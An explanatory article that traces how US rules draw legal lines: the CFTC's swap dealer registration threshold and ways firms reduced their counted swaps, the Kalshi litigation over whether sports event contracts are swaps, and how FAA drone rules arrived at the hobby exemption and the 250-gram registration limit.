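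It received 43 letters. More than two dozen opposed a cut to $3 billion or supported $8 billion, among them letters from banks, energy associations, farm cooperatives, and ISDA, the dealers' trade body, which O'Malia had left the CFTC to run in 2014. (His later job is not evidence that ISDA influenced his vote in 2012.)

The main argument in these letters was that small dealers would leave the market. SVB Financial, a bank group, estimated that registration would cost a firm $8 million to $10 million at first and $2 million a year afterwards. A regional bank that sells a few interest-rate swaps to its borrowers might earn less than that from the swaps and stop selling them, leaving the borrowers to buy from the largest banks. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric companies, and another power association jointly argued that a low limit would leave too little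 room for rises in energy prices. Eleven of the letters also favoured considering a limit above $8 billion.

There were fewer opponents. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, argued that Congress had exempted only minimal dealing, and that billions of dollars and thousands of trades could not be minimal. Six senators agreed that the limit should be lower. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition with similar aims, accepted that the data supported an $8 billion limit for some financial swaps but wanted a lower one for energy and other physical commodities, where $8 billion might be a much larger share of the market.

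### What the CFTC's data showed

By 2018 the CFTC could examine a year of reported trades from 2017. Its staff estimated how much of the market would involve at least one dealer above each threshold. The estimates cover swaps on interest rates, credit, currencies and shares.

| Threshold | Share of notional amount | Share of trades | Share of counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 99.96% | 99.83% | 90.75% |
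| $8 billion | 99.95% | 99.77% | 88.80% |
| $100 billion | 99.88% | 99.20% | 81.19% |

The best argument for the $8 billion limit is that a few very large dealers are on one side of nearly every trade. Cutting the limit to $3 billion would therefore have added only $19 billion of swaps to the roughly $221 trillion already covered. If registering dealers is meant to prevent another AIG, firms with between $3 billion and $8 billion of swaps dealing hardly matter for that purpose.

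Registration also protects customers, and the figures on that protection are less one-sided. At a $3 billion threshold, another 680 counterparties would have traded with at least one registered dealer, raising the share who did so by 1.96 percentage points. The CFTC called the benefit of lowering the threshold very limited, but then refused to raise it to $20 billion partly because the same share would fall by 2.80 points. The similar size of these changes suggests that the agency also gave considerable weight to keeping the threshold where it was. It argued that a stable threshold helps firms plan.

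The method had weaknesses too. Trade reports did not show whether a firm was dealing or hedging, so the staff removed funds, insurers and most commercial end-users from the list of possible dealers, then counted a remaining firm as a likely dealer only if it had at least ten counterparties. Better Markets objected that a firm with nine customers could still be a dealer. The CFTC replied that 83% of registered dealers had ten or more counterparties, which means the other 17% would have failed the staff's test.

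There was a larger gap in the gas company's market, where the staff could not reliably calculate notional amounts for physical commodity swaps because the contracts came in too many units, grades and locations. They counted trades and counterparties instead, and found that about 86% of these swaps involved a registered dealer, compared with more than 99% in the other markets. Americans for Financial Reform pointed out that roughly half the firms with ten or more counterparties in commodity swaps were not registered as dealers.

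The CFTC answered that many of those firms were mainly producers or merchants, and that some might be below $3 billion anyway. Both points are plausible, but without notional amounts the agency couldn't show how many firms a lower limit would cover. Its data were good evidence for an $8 billion limit in financial swaps but much weaker evidence for one in energy, even though energy companies had been among the most determined opponents of a lower limit.

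### Changing what counts toward the limit

The 2018 proposal would also have let firms exclude several kinds of swap from their totals, including more of the swaps that banks sell with loans and more swaps used for hedging. Regulators also sought views on excluding swaps traded on exchanges or sent to clearing houses. A firm with $20 billion of swaps could have stayed under an $8 billion limit if enough of them no longer counted.

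In *Statement of Dissent of Commissioner Rostin Behnam* (2018), Behnam objected mainly that Congress had told the CFTC and SEC to define a swap dealer together, and that the CFTC was now rewriting the definition alone by calling its changes adjustments to the de minimis exception. He did not object to the $8 billion threshold. The proposal would also have let one division director decide how firms calculated notional amounts, which Behnam thought offered "an opportunity for mischief". He also complained that staff had added an alternative with a $20 billion ceiling less than 17 hours before they planned to submit the final text.

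The CFTC dropped the extra exceptions in November 2018 and adopted only the $8 billion figure. Behnam then voted for it, as did Commissioner Dan Berkovitz. Berkovitz said the CFTC may decide alone how much dealing triggers registration, but must decide with the SEC which dealing counts toward that amount. He estimated that the five categories under discussion probably made up more than half of all notional trading.

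The threshold was still $8 billion in January 2026, according to *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Seeks to Expand Hedging Options for Energy End-Users*, by the law firm Baker Botts. But in a "no-action letter" issued on December 19, 2025, the CFTC's staff promised not to recommend enforcement against firms that leave certain energy swaps out of their totals. For a swap to qualify, the customer must be a non-financial company that produces, processes, uses or trades the fuel, and must enter the swap solely for that business.

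The Edison Electric Institute had requested the change, arguing that volatile prices could push a firm over the $8 billion threshold even if its dealing had not changed (Cadwalader, *CFTC Energy End-User Swaps Pilot Program Reflects Renewed Reassessment*, 2026). The CFTC said in its announcement, reprinted by Mondo Visione, that the programme could save American consumers billions of dollars on energy.

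The gas company's case shows that the institute was right about prices, but the staff could have dealt with that problem by adjusting the limit for fuel prices or counting units of gas. Their letter went much further. All the gas company's customers are factories and power stations that burn gas, so its total falls from $5 billion to zero, and it could sell $50 billion of the same swaps without registering. The rules on dealers' conduct would protect the same customers whose swaps no longer count. Those customers may prefer a wider choice of sellers to that protection, especially if few large banks want their business.

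The CFTC presented the change as a pilot, but Stephan Ariyan explains in *CFTC Grants Relief for Energy Commodity End-User Swaps from Dealer Threshold* that the relief continues until a CFTC rule or guidance on the subject takes effect. Cadwalader describes it as lasting three months, which is only the period for which each firm must send monthly reports. Berkovitz's 2018 objection seems to apply here, since the letter changes which dealing counts toward the threshold and the SEC had no part in it. However, a staff letter does not bind the commission, and a later letter could withdraw it.

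Behnam and Berkovitz both asked for closer study of physical commodity swaps when they voted for the 2018 rule. In July 2026 the CFTC instead dropped Dodd-Frank-era reporting requirements for these swaps, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026).

The SEC's separate threshold for dealers in security-based swaps also has a planned reduction. In May 2026 the agency published a staff report on it and asked for comments (SEC, 2026). The higher limits will remain until May 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Mulls Lower Thresholds for Major Swap Dealer Regulations* (2026).

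### How energy swaps became futures

Firms could also lower their swap totals without a rule change, by replacing swaps with other kinds of contracts. The new definition of a swap took effect on October 12, 2012, and dealers had to begin adding up their totals. On October 15 the exchange operator ICE converted all its cleared energy swaps into futures. It had planned to do this in January 2013 but moved the date forward so that its customers would not have to count the contracts as swaps in the meantime.

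The new futures served the same purpose as the old swaps, on largely the same terms and through the same clearing houses. Only swaps count toward the dealer threshold, so a company that moved all its dealing into the new futures would have had nothing to count, even under the $100 million limit of 2010. Dealers had fought in the 1990s to keep their swaps from being called futures, but energy traders welcomed the label once swaps were regulated more heavily.

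The CFTC held a public meeting on the move from swaps to futures in January 2013, but did not reclassify the contracts. This was reasonable, since the CFTC also regulates futures and exchange trading makes prices visible. Customers lost the protection of the conduct rules for swap dealers, but those rules matter less when the customer is buying a standard contract on an exchange.

The switch to futures also makes it harder to judge the threshold from swap totals, because dealer regulation can appear to cover the swap market well when some of the business has moved elsewhere. In its 2018 letter to the CFTC, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a research and advocacy group, said the swap market had shrunk partly because of the switch.

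### How US banks dropped guarantees

A bank could also keep the swap but change which company in its group was responsible for it. Large US banks sell many swaps through foreign affiliates, such as a subsidiary in London. The US parent often guaranteed these contracts, so the customer could claim from the parent if the affiliate could not pay. In July 2013 the CFTC issued guidance that applied many of its swap rules to guaranteed affiliates even when they traded with foreign customers. Without a guarantee, most of those rules did not apply to such trades.

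Over the following year, several of the largest US banks removed the guarantees from many of their contracts. Their traders could still sell the same swaps to the same customers. The volume of these trades is hard to establish because they no longer had to appear in the public US data, but Reuters reported in August 2015 that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades seemed to have disappeared from that data.

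Customers did give up a legal claim on the parent, so the change was not purely paperwork. Still, a bank might well rescue a subsidiary it has not guaranteed, because letting it fail would frighten the bank's other creditors. The risk could therefore return to the United States even if no contract required the bank to cover the subsidiary's losses.

The CFTC first tried to stop relying on that clause. In 2016 it applied its collateral rules to any foreign subsidiary whose accounts the US parent consolidates with its own, with or without a guarantee, and in October it proposed using the same test for the dealer threshold. This test would have been much harder to avoid, because a bank would have had to give up control of the subsidiary rather than just delete a guarantee. Western Union, which sells currency contracts to businesses, objected in a letter to the CFTC that the proposal would put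 some firms at an unfair disadvantage and intrude on other countries' regulation. The Japanese Bankers Association raised a different problem with the cross-border rules, saying that foreign firms that were not registered dealers were avoiding American customers, which had split the market in two.

The agency never adopted the 2016 proposal on the threshold. In 2020 it issued a cross-border rule that defined "guarantee" more narrowly and created a category for certain high-risk foreign subsidiaries. This category left out most subsidiaries of large banks because banking regulators already supervised them. Some requirements continued to follow the broader 2013 guidance. On December 9, 2025, CFTC staff let firms use the 2020 definitions for more of those requirements, which then covered fewer firms and trades, as Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Relief to Simplify Cross-Border Swaps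 Regulation* (2026) explains.

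## Prediction markets that want to be called swaps

Swap dealers and energy companies have mostly wanted fewer of their contracts to count as swaps, but Kalshi, an online exchange for contracts on future events, wants its sports contracts to count. Federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses. If a contract on a football game is a swap, Kalshi can argue that state gambling law does not apply to it.

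State law is much stricter than federal law. Eleven states ban sports betting outright and eight more allow it only at physical venues, according to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Manatt. In the other states a firm needs a state licence, and no prediction market has one. Under federal law, a licensed exchange can offer a new contract from the business day after it certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the rules.

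Kalshi did this with sports contracts in January 2025. Sports made up more than 90% of its trades that year and 95% of its revenue, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), one of three federal appeals court rulings on these contracts. Kalshi has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

### A $24 contract on the Eagles

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1 or $100, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, according to IMGL (2025), an association of gambling lawyers. *Sportsbooks or Commodity Exchanges* reports that "yes" on the Philadelphia Eagles winning the NFC Championship football game once traded at 24 cents on Kalshi.

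Suppose each contract pays $1 and there are no fees. A fan who buys 100 "yes" contracts at 24 cents each pays $24, and whoever takes the other side pays $76. If the Eagles win, the fan collects $100. If the price rises to 40 cents before the game, the fan can sell for a $16 profit. A sportsbook sets the odds and pays the winners itself, but a fan could stake the same $24 there to collect the same $100.

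Now suppose a bar in Philadelphia expects an extra $1,000 of profit if the Eagles win. Its owner buys 1,000 "no" contracts for $760. If the Eagles lose, the contracts pay $1,000, a gain of $240. If they win, the owner loses the $760 but makes the extra $1,000, also a gain of $240. The owner has used the contracts the way a company uses an interest-rate swap, while the fan has only made a bet.

### The event branch of the definition

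Kalshi relies on the part of the 2010 definition that covers contracts whose payments depend on whether, or to what extent, an event or contingency occurs. The event or contingency must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

Congress did not specify whom the consequence must affect, or how large or direct it must be. Unlike the part of the definition that covers interest-rate swaps, this part does not require the contract to shift a financial risk, so it covers the fan's contract as well as the bar owner's.

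Congress used tighter language elsewhere in the same act. The SEC regulates some swaps that depend on an event at a company, but only if the event "directly affects" the company's finances, as the CFTC and SEC noted in a 2026 request for comment. This supports Kalshi, because it suggests that Congress knew how to require a close link and chose not to for other swaps. But Congress wrote the tighter phrase to divide work between the two agencies, and may not have been thinking about gambling in either provision.

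Congress addressed gambling in a separate clause, known as the special rule. It lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, "gaming" or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Kalshi argues the rule proves that Congress wanted the CFTC, not the states, to decide which gaming contracts to allow. The states reply that the CFTC already decided in 2011, when it adopted a regulation under which an exchange "shall not list" contracts that involve gaming.

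### The Third Circuit's reading

In April 2026 the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, became the first federal appeals court to rule on the question. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), it voted two to one to stop New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi while the case continued.

New Jersey argued that the result of a game must be "joined or connected" with a financial instrument or measure. The majority answered that the statute requires only that the result be associated with a potential consequence, and that a game affects sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and local communities. It then held that the CFTC's authority over trading on licensed exchanges displaces state gambling law there. In its view, enforcing New Jersey's law would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress meant to end when it created the CFTC in 1974.

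The majority's brief reasoning works better for some contracts than for others. A championship game plainly matters to the bar owner. But *A Swap By Any Other Name*, a commentary by another law firm, Morvillo Abramowitz, objects that the majority ignored bets on events within a game, such as what kind of pitch a baseball pitcher will throw next. The type of pitch would probably not cost any sponsor money.

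The ruling is also weaker than it looks because it came early in the case, when Kalshi had to show only a "reasonable" chance of winning, which the court said could be below 50%.

Judge Jane Roth dissented. She accepted that on a plain reading the contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition, but thought that reading had absurd results. The 2010 Act makes it illegal for ordinary people to enter into a swap outside a licensed exchange. If a bet on the Eagles is a swap, everyone who places such a bet at a casino is breaking federal law, and so are two neighbours who bet on a game of ping-pong.

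Roth left the definition undecided because she thought New Jersey should win either way. Courts presume that Congress does not override the states' traditional powers unless it clearly says so, and states have long regulated gambling. The majority responded to the ping-pong example by saying that the CFTC and SEC have the power to "further define" swaps and could exclude such far-fetched cases.

### The Ninth and Sixth Circuits disagree

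On August 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada. Its three judges agreed on the result and found that the sports contracts were probably not swaps.

One of their arguments is that, in ordinary speech, the "event" is the game and the winner is its outcome. On this view, a contract on whether the Super Bowl takes place could be a swap, but a contract on who wins it could not. This argument is the weakest part of the opinion because the statute also covers a "contingency", which one dictionary that Kalshi cited defines as something liable to happen as a result of something else. A final score seems to qualify. The court conceded that dictionaries did not settle the matter.

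The court put more weight on the phrase "associated with". To show how broad the definition is, Kalshi had argued that practically every event has a potential economic consequence. The judges took this as a reason to read the phrase narrowly, since otherwise the definition would exclude almost nothing. They held that the link to an economic consequence must be inherent in the event, so knock-on effects such as the bar's extra trade don't count. But this test does not easily account for weather swaps, which Congress listed by name. A frost, like a touchdown, is not in itself a financial event, and it costs a fruit grower money only through its effect on the crop. The court said that weather differs from the winner of a game but did not explain how.

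Roth's argument is the best because it relies on the statute rather than on anyone's sense of what a bet is. The Ninth Circuit compared a customer who bets at Caesars Sportsbook on the Las Vegas Raiders winning by more than 7.5 points with one who buys a Kalshi contract on the same outcome. The definition of a swap doesn't distinguish between them. The ping-pong example was no longer far-fetched, because Kalshi was offering contracts on table tennis.

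The court also held that the CFTC's 2011 regulation bars the contracts whether or not they are swaps. Kalshi denied that the contracts involve gaming, but it had taken the opposite position two years earlier, in 2024, when it was fighting the CFTC for the right to offer contracts on elections. To show that an election is not a game, Kalshi gave a sporting event as the classic example of gaming in its brief and added that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets."

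Kalshi's change of position shows what it stood to gain, but neither that change nor legislators' recollections can settle what Congress meant in 2010. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Former Members of Congress* (2025) supported Kalshi in the Third Circuit. One of the seven, Blanche Lincoln, had co-signed the 2010 letter reassuring companies that hedge. The Ninth Circuit declined to use legislative history at all.

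A third appeals court sided with the states on September 25. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), which covered cases from Ohio and Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit held that Kalshi had not shown its sports contracts to be swaps, and that state gambling laws would apply even if they were. The second holding is the bigger threat to Kalshi because it means that a more favorable definition of a swap would not protect the company from state law in the Sixth Circuit. Such a definition would protect it in the Ninth Circuit, which accepted that federal law displaces state regulation of genuine swaps on a licensed exchange.

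### The petitions to the Supreme Court

On September 2, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case. In its petition, the state asks whether state-licensed sportsbooks have been violating federal law for 16 years (Dorson, 2026). Ohio and 38 other states, the National Football League and a Native American tribe then urged the Court to hear the case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*).

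By November 9, three Supreme Court petitions were pending in two of the appeals court cases, according to Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Vladeck, a legal scholar who writes about the Court, expects it to step in, perhaps during its current term. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three petitions would not let the justices decide whether the statute expressly overrides state law, which would leave the dispute only partly resolved. Kalshi has also asked all the judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear its case there.

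In late October, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. The CFTC had sued Utah the day before to protect the company from the state's gambling laws.

Kalshi's opponents have commercial interests too. Casinos, tribes and licensed sportsbooks pay for the right to take bets and would lose customers to a rival that doesn't pay. A Nevada casino association joined the state's case as a party.

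### The CFTC's October rules

The CFTC opposed Kalshi in court in 2024. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that by April 2026, under new leadership, the agency was suing Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois over their attempts to apply gambling laws to prediction markets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* raises the possibility of "regulatory collusion with an upstart industry". The agency's shift suited the industry, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires showing that the industry caused it. A new chairman with different views could explain the shift instead.

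VitalLaw's *CFTC: sportsbook wagers are not 'swaps' but sports-related event contracts are* (2026) describes two rules on the definition of a swap that the CFTC issued on October 9. The first excludes casino games and sportsbook wagers, and was to take effect as soon as the government published it. The second is a proposal to explicitly include event contracts in the definition, including those on sports, politics, culture and the weather.

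The exclusion answers the objection that Kalshi's reading would make every casino customer a lawbreaker. It does so without looking at the economics of the bet. One test is whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the firm that offers it. The exclusion also depends on whether the firm offers it on an organised exchange. The fan's $24 bet on the Eagles therefore has a different status in each place:

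| | Licensed sportsbook | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and payout | $24 to win $100 | $24 to win $100 |
| Who takes the other side | The sportsbook | Another trader, sometimes a Kalshi affiliate |
| Who supervises the firm | A state or tribal gaming authority | The CFTC |
| CFTC's position | Not a swap | A swap, under the proposed rule |

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. It leaves sportsbooks under their existing regulators, and firms can easily tell which side they are on. The CFTC did something similar in 2012, when it said products historically treated as insurance are not swaps. Trading on an exchange also makes a difference to customers. The fan can sell at 40 cents before the game, and Kalshi points out that its exchange, unlike a casino, doesn't set the odds or profit when customers lose.

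The CFTC's reasons are less convincing as an account of what a swap is. It argued that casino bets are not swaps because they are private deals between a customer and a "house" that sets the price, and because no clearing house stands behind them. But companies often buy interest-rate swaps from their banks on the same terms. The CFTC's 1993 exemption even barred the parties from trading swaps the way they would on an exchange. If private dealing disqualified a contract, the contracts Congress had most in mind in 2010 would not be swaps.

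The agency also found no sign that Congress meant to count gambling products as swaps, and no one in the derivatives trade who called them that. The Ninth Circuit had used the point about Congress against Kalshi.

The exclusion is also close to circular. A bet falls outside the federal definition because a state regulates it as gambling, but Kalshi argues that states may not regulate its bets as gambling because they meet the federal definition. In practice, a firm could choose its regulator by choosing its licence. For example, a sportsbook that disliked its state's taxes could set up a federally licensed exchange and offer much the same bets there.

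The rules may not persuade the courts, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Ninth Circuit refused to do so. The CFTC's best reply is that Congress expressly allowed the agencies to define swaps further, which is the argument the Third Circuit gave. Kalshi has already told the Sixth Circuit that the October proposals "substantially undermine" the September ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling* (2026).

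The CFTC had also proposed to change its 2011 ban on gaming contracts. According to the law firm Freshfields, the agency said the new version only codified its practice of reviewing contracts case by case. The Ninth Circuit held that the old ban applied until the agency amended it. On December 4 the CFTC issued its final rule on contracts against the public interest. Lawyers may now have to reargue the part of the Nevada case about the ban, but the court's finding that the contracts are probably not swaps didn't depend on it.

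### Earnings calls and perpetual futures

Some event contracts raise the older question of which federal agency regulates them. Kalshi's customers can bet on what an executive will say on an earnings call, according to Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). The SEC may have jurisdiction over such a contract if the remark "directly affects" the company's finances, but probably not if it is only a word the executive happens to use. In their June 2026 request for comment, the CFTC and SEC asked whether "directly affects" needs clarifying, and how to tell an event contract on a share price from an ordinary stock option.

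They also asked about "perpetual" contracts. Unlike an ordinary future, a perpetual future has no end date, and buyers and sellers make regular payments to each other that keep its price close to that of the underlying asset. Those payments resemble the ones in a swap, but traders use the contract much like an ordinary future. CME, the Chicago exchange operator, has gone to court over whether perpetual futures are swaps. The label also matters to dealers because futures do not count toward the $8 billion registration threshold.

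## The hobby exemption and the 250-gram line for drones

Whether a derivative counts as a swap or a future can depend on what the industry calls it, but names matter less in US aviation law. Congress defines an aircraft as "any contrivance" invented, used or designed to fly in the air, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

The drone industry's main US trade body, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, and many of its members preferred terms such as "unmanned aircraft system" to "drone". At the association's August 2013 convention in Washington, reporters had to log on to the wifi with the password "DONTSAYDRONES", according to Breaking Defense (2013). The Washington Times (2013) reported from the convention that the effort to replace the word had "failed miserably". Sixteen months later the association used "drones" in its own safety campaign,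 and its head told Breaking Defense (2014) that the meaning of the word had changed. The word "drone" mattered far less than the word "model". A new name might have improved the industry's image, but it could not have changed any legal duty, because the definition of an aircraft does not mention drones.

### Raphael Pirker's flight

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to take aerial photographs and video for a client. The FAA alleged that he flew it at altitudes from 10 to 1,500 feet, under a crane, through a tunnel with moving traffic, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge it. The agency ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly.

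Pirker replied that his plane was a model aircraft, not an "aircraft" under the rule. In March 2014 an administrative law judge agreed. The FAA's voluntary 1981 guidance on models asked hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from populated areas. The judge inferred from the phrase "model aircraft" that the agency had meant to treat models as something other than aircraft. Otherwise, he reasoned, someone who threw a paper plane could be subject to federal aviation rules.

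The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties, reversed the decision that November. In *Michael P. Huerta v. Raphael Pirker* (2014), it called the definitions of an aircraft "as broad as they are clear" and found nothing in them that excluded models or required a person on board. The FAA could choose not to pursue people who flew models, but models would still meet the definition. Pirker later settled for $1,100.

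The board's reading of the text is hard to fault, but it relied on the FAA's restraint to deal with the paper-plane problem. Swap dealers had objected to the same kind of arrangement in the 1990s, because a later official could prohibit what an earlier one had tolerated. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq pointed out that the ruling also didn't settle whether a plane could still be a "model" if someone was paying for the flight.

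### What the hobbyists obtained

The FAA had been sorting drones by purpose since 2007, when it announced that its mandatory rules applied to commercial drones and that its voluntary guidance still applied to recreational ones. That policy was only a notice, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the hobbyists' national association, wanted hobbyists' protection written into statute.

In February 2011 Senator James Inhofe won an amendment to an aviation bill that exempted models flown for "recreational, sport, competition, or academic purposes", according to the association's *AMA Works to Amend Reauthorization Bill Providing Relief for Model Aviation* (2011). A year later a revised version became section 336 of the *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012*. It barred the FAA from making any new rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions:

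- Its owner flew it strictly for hobby or recreation.
- The flight followed the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization" and took place within that organization's programming.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless such an organization had certified it.
- It gave way to manned aircraft.
- The operator told the airport and its control tower before flying within five miles.

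The conference committee that wrote the final text replaced sport, competition and academic purposes with "hobby". A university engineering class could have used the Senate version's exemption but probably not the final one. The committee also added the condition about airports and a clause preserving the FAA's power to act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

There is strong evidence that the AMA obtained this clause. Hanson (2012), in *AMA in Action*, described it to members as the culmination of four years' work by the association, and *Special Rule for Model Aircraft Remains Intact* (2016), on the AMA's blog, called it "the AMA amendment". The conference report describes a community-based organization as a membership association that publishes safety guidelines, works with schools and speaks for its members to government, a description that closely fits the AMA. The clause therefore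 gave hobbyists a reason to follow the AMA's rules and perhaps to join. However, Hanson warned members not to treat the clause as a total exemption.

Section 336 made the exemption depend on the purpose of the flight. In 2013, the FAA could make no new rule about a hobbyist flying a camera drone over her own house if she followed the AMA's guidelines. If a neighbour paid her $50 to photograph his roof with the same drone, that flight was no more dangerous, but it was illegal without the FAA's authorization, as an FAA notice to its inspectors explained.

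The distinction between hobby and paid flights made more sense when hobbyists mostly flew at club fields, among experienced members and away from crowds, while paid flights tend to go where the customers are. At that time, a flight's purpose roughly indicated how dangerous it was. It no longer did once shops began selling camera drones that a beginner could fly over a street.

### John Taylor's two lawsuits

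In December 2015 the FAA issued a rule requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. An owner had to pay $5, provide a name and addresses, and mark each drone with a registration number. Failing to register could bring fines and up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued the FAA. The agency argued that it had not made a new rule, because the law had always required owners to register their aircraft and models were aircraft. It had merely decided, it said, to start enforcing the requirement for models. The FAA had won the Pirker case with the same broad definition of aircraft.

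In May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for Taylor in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, in an opinion by Kavanaugh (2017). Section 336 forbade any FAA rule "regarding a model aircraft", and the FAA's registration rule had created a new process, fee and penalties for people who previously had no dealings with the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," Kavanaugh wrote. He accepted that registration might improve safety, and said Congress could repeal the ban. The legal definition of an aircraft was still as broad as before, but the FAA could not use it to make new rules for model aircraft.

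In December 2017, about seven months after Taylor's victory, Congress restored the registration rule through a clause in the annual defence act. A lawyer who had helped challenge the rule quotes the clause on the Rupprecht Law site.

Taylor had also challenged Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones, which require a pilot certificate and restrict where and when people can fly. He lost that case in July 2018. Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, explained that section 336 protected only models that met all five conditions, and that a hobbyist who missed one had to follow Part 107. So someone who flew a shop-bought drone in the park, with no connection to any club's programme, had probably never been exempt. Many people thought otherwise, and Kavanaugh's opinion may have encouraged that belief, since it quoted the ban on new rules without setting out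 the five conditions. Garland added in a footnote that the registration rule had failed because it covered every model, including those that section 336 protected.

### Why drone companies wanted hobbyists regulated

In April 2018 the Commercial Drone Alliance, a group led by figures in the commercial drone business, lobbied to bring hobbyists under FAA regulation, whereas companies usually lobby to get themselves out of a definition. In its release, *Hobbyist and Model Aircraft Should be Regulated by the FAA* (2018), the alliance called on Congress to repeal section 336. DroneDJ reported that Amazon's delivery-drone business, which was not a member, also wanted hobbyists under the same rules.

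Companies already subject to Part 107 would lose nothing and gain a good deal if the FAA regulated hobbyists too. Delivery drones would share low airspace with hobby drones, and the companies wanted every drone to broadcast its identity so that traffic systems could keep them apart. Under section 336, the FAA could not require exempt model aircraft to do so. The alliance also pointed out that more than 873,000 hobbyists had registered by the end of 2017, with an estimated 1.1 million drones, and that the FAA expected 2.4 million drones within five years.

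The hobbyists had a serious case against repeal. *AMA Response to Commercial Drone Alliance* cited a safety record of more than eighty years and said the association already managed the flying of 200,000 members, at no cost to an agency that was struggling to keep up with commercial applications. Repeal would add to the agency's workload. The association objected to for-profit companies dictating a law that would abolish part of the hobby, but it was willing to clarify whom section 336 covered and to accept remote identification for more sophisticated drones. The alliance's co-director, Lisa Ellman, conceded that model flyers had been "flying safely for decades".

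The two sides were largely describing different drone owners. The AMA's record came from its members, who would have made up less than a quarter of registered owners even if all of them had registered. The alliance's figures mostly described owners outside the AMA, many of whom section 336 did not protect. The best argument for repeal was therefore that the exemption made enforcement harder. A police officer watching a drone over a park can't tell whether its owner is flying for fun, or under whose guidelines. If the FAA can't require identification for exempt drones, it will have trouble finding the ones that aren't exempt.

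The House of Representatives first considered adding a "recreational" category for casual flyers who were not hobbyists in the AMA's sense. The law firm Wiley objected in *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill* that the new category would not fully close the gap, because some drones would remain exempt under section 336.

In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336. The replacement still has a purpose test, so people who fly strictly for recreation can avoid Part 107. But they have to pass a safety test, register, and get authorization to fly in controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports. The new law also expressly lets the FAA make registration and remote identification rules for them. The alliance got most of what it had asked for. But the Transportation Department's general counsel had also criticised the old exemption, so the companies may not have caused the change.

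### How the task force reached 250 grams

The registration rule needed a minimum weight so that owners would not have to register every flying toy. In October 2015 the FAA set up a task force to suggest one. Its 25 members included drone makers such as DJI and Parrot, the retailers Best Buy and Walmart, two Amazon divisions, the AMA, and groups representing airline pilots, airport executives and police chiefs. They met for three days in November and published *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) later that month.

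The members considered limits based on what a drone could do, such as how high it could fly, whether it could navigate by itself and whether it carried a camera. They chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand and apply. They then asked how much a drone could weigh before it would be too dangerous if it fell on someone's head.

Their starting point was an estimate, originally from Britain's defence ministry, that an object striking a person's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing them. Energy depends on mass and speed:

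E = ½mv², so m = 2E/v²

A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. For a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres, with a drag coefficient of 0.3, the task force put that final speed at 25 metres per second. The mass is then:

m = 2 × 80 / 25² = 0.256 kg

The task force also gave the speed as 57 miles per hour, which is nearer 25.5 metres per second and yields 0.246 kg. The two figures differ because of rounding. A heavier drone of the same shape falls faster, so the exact method is to solve for mass and speed together. At the final speed, mg = ½ρSCv², where ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg per cubic metre), S the drone's area and C its drag coefficient. Combining the two equations gives:

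m² = EρSC/g = 80 × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 / 9.81, so m ≈ 0.245 kg

The calculation therefore supports 250 grams as a round number, but only for a drone of that size and shape. For a drone with twice the drag, the same calculation would give about 346 grams.

### The risk estimate and its critics

The task force also estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed that the drone fails and falls once in 100 flight hours, over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), of whom a fifth are outdoors and unprotected:

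0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force compared it with an accepted level of about 1 × 10⁻⁹ for commercial air transport and an actual level of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. It judged the drone's risk reasonably acceptable.

Some of the assumptions are cautious, since the rules already restricted flying over bystanders. Another assumption, that each person is a point on the ground, probably understates the risk. The formula counts only the drone's own area, but a person's head and shoulders are a larger target than a point.

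A bigger problem is that the estimate does little to justify the 250-gram limit, which comes from the choice of 80 joules. If a heavier drone of the same size killed everyone it hit, the 0.3 would become 1 and the result would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, still some 300 times safer than general aviation. Several members also asked why drones should have to be safer than private planes at all.

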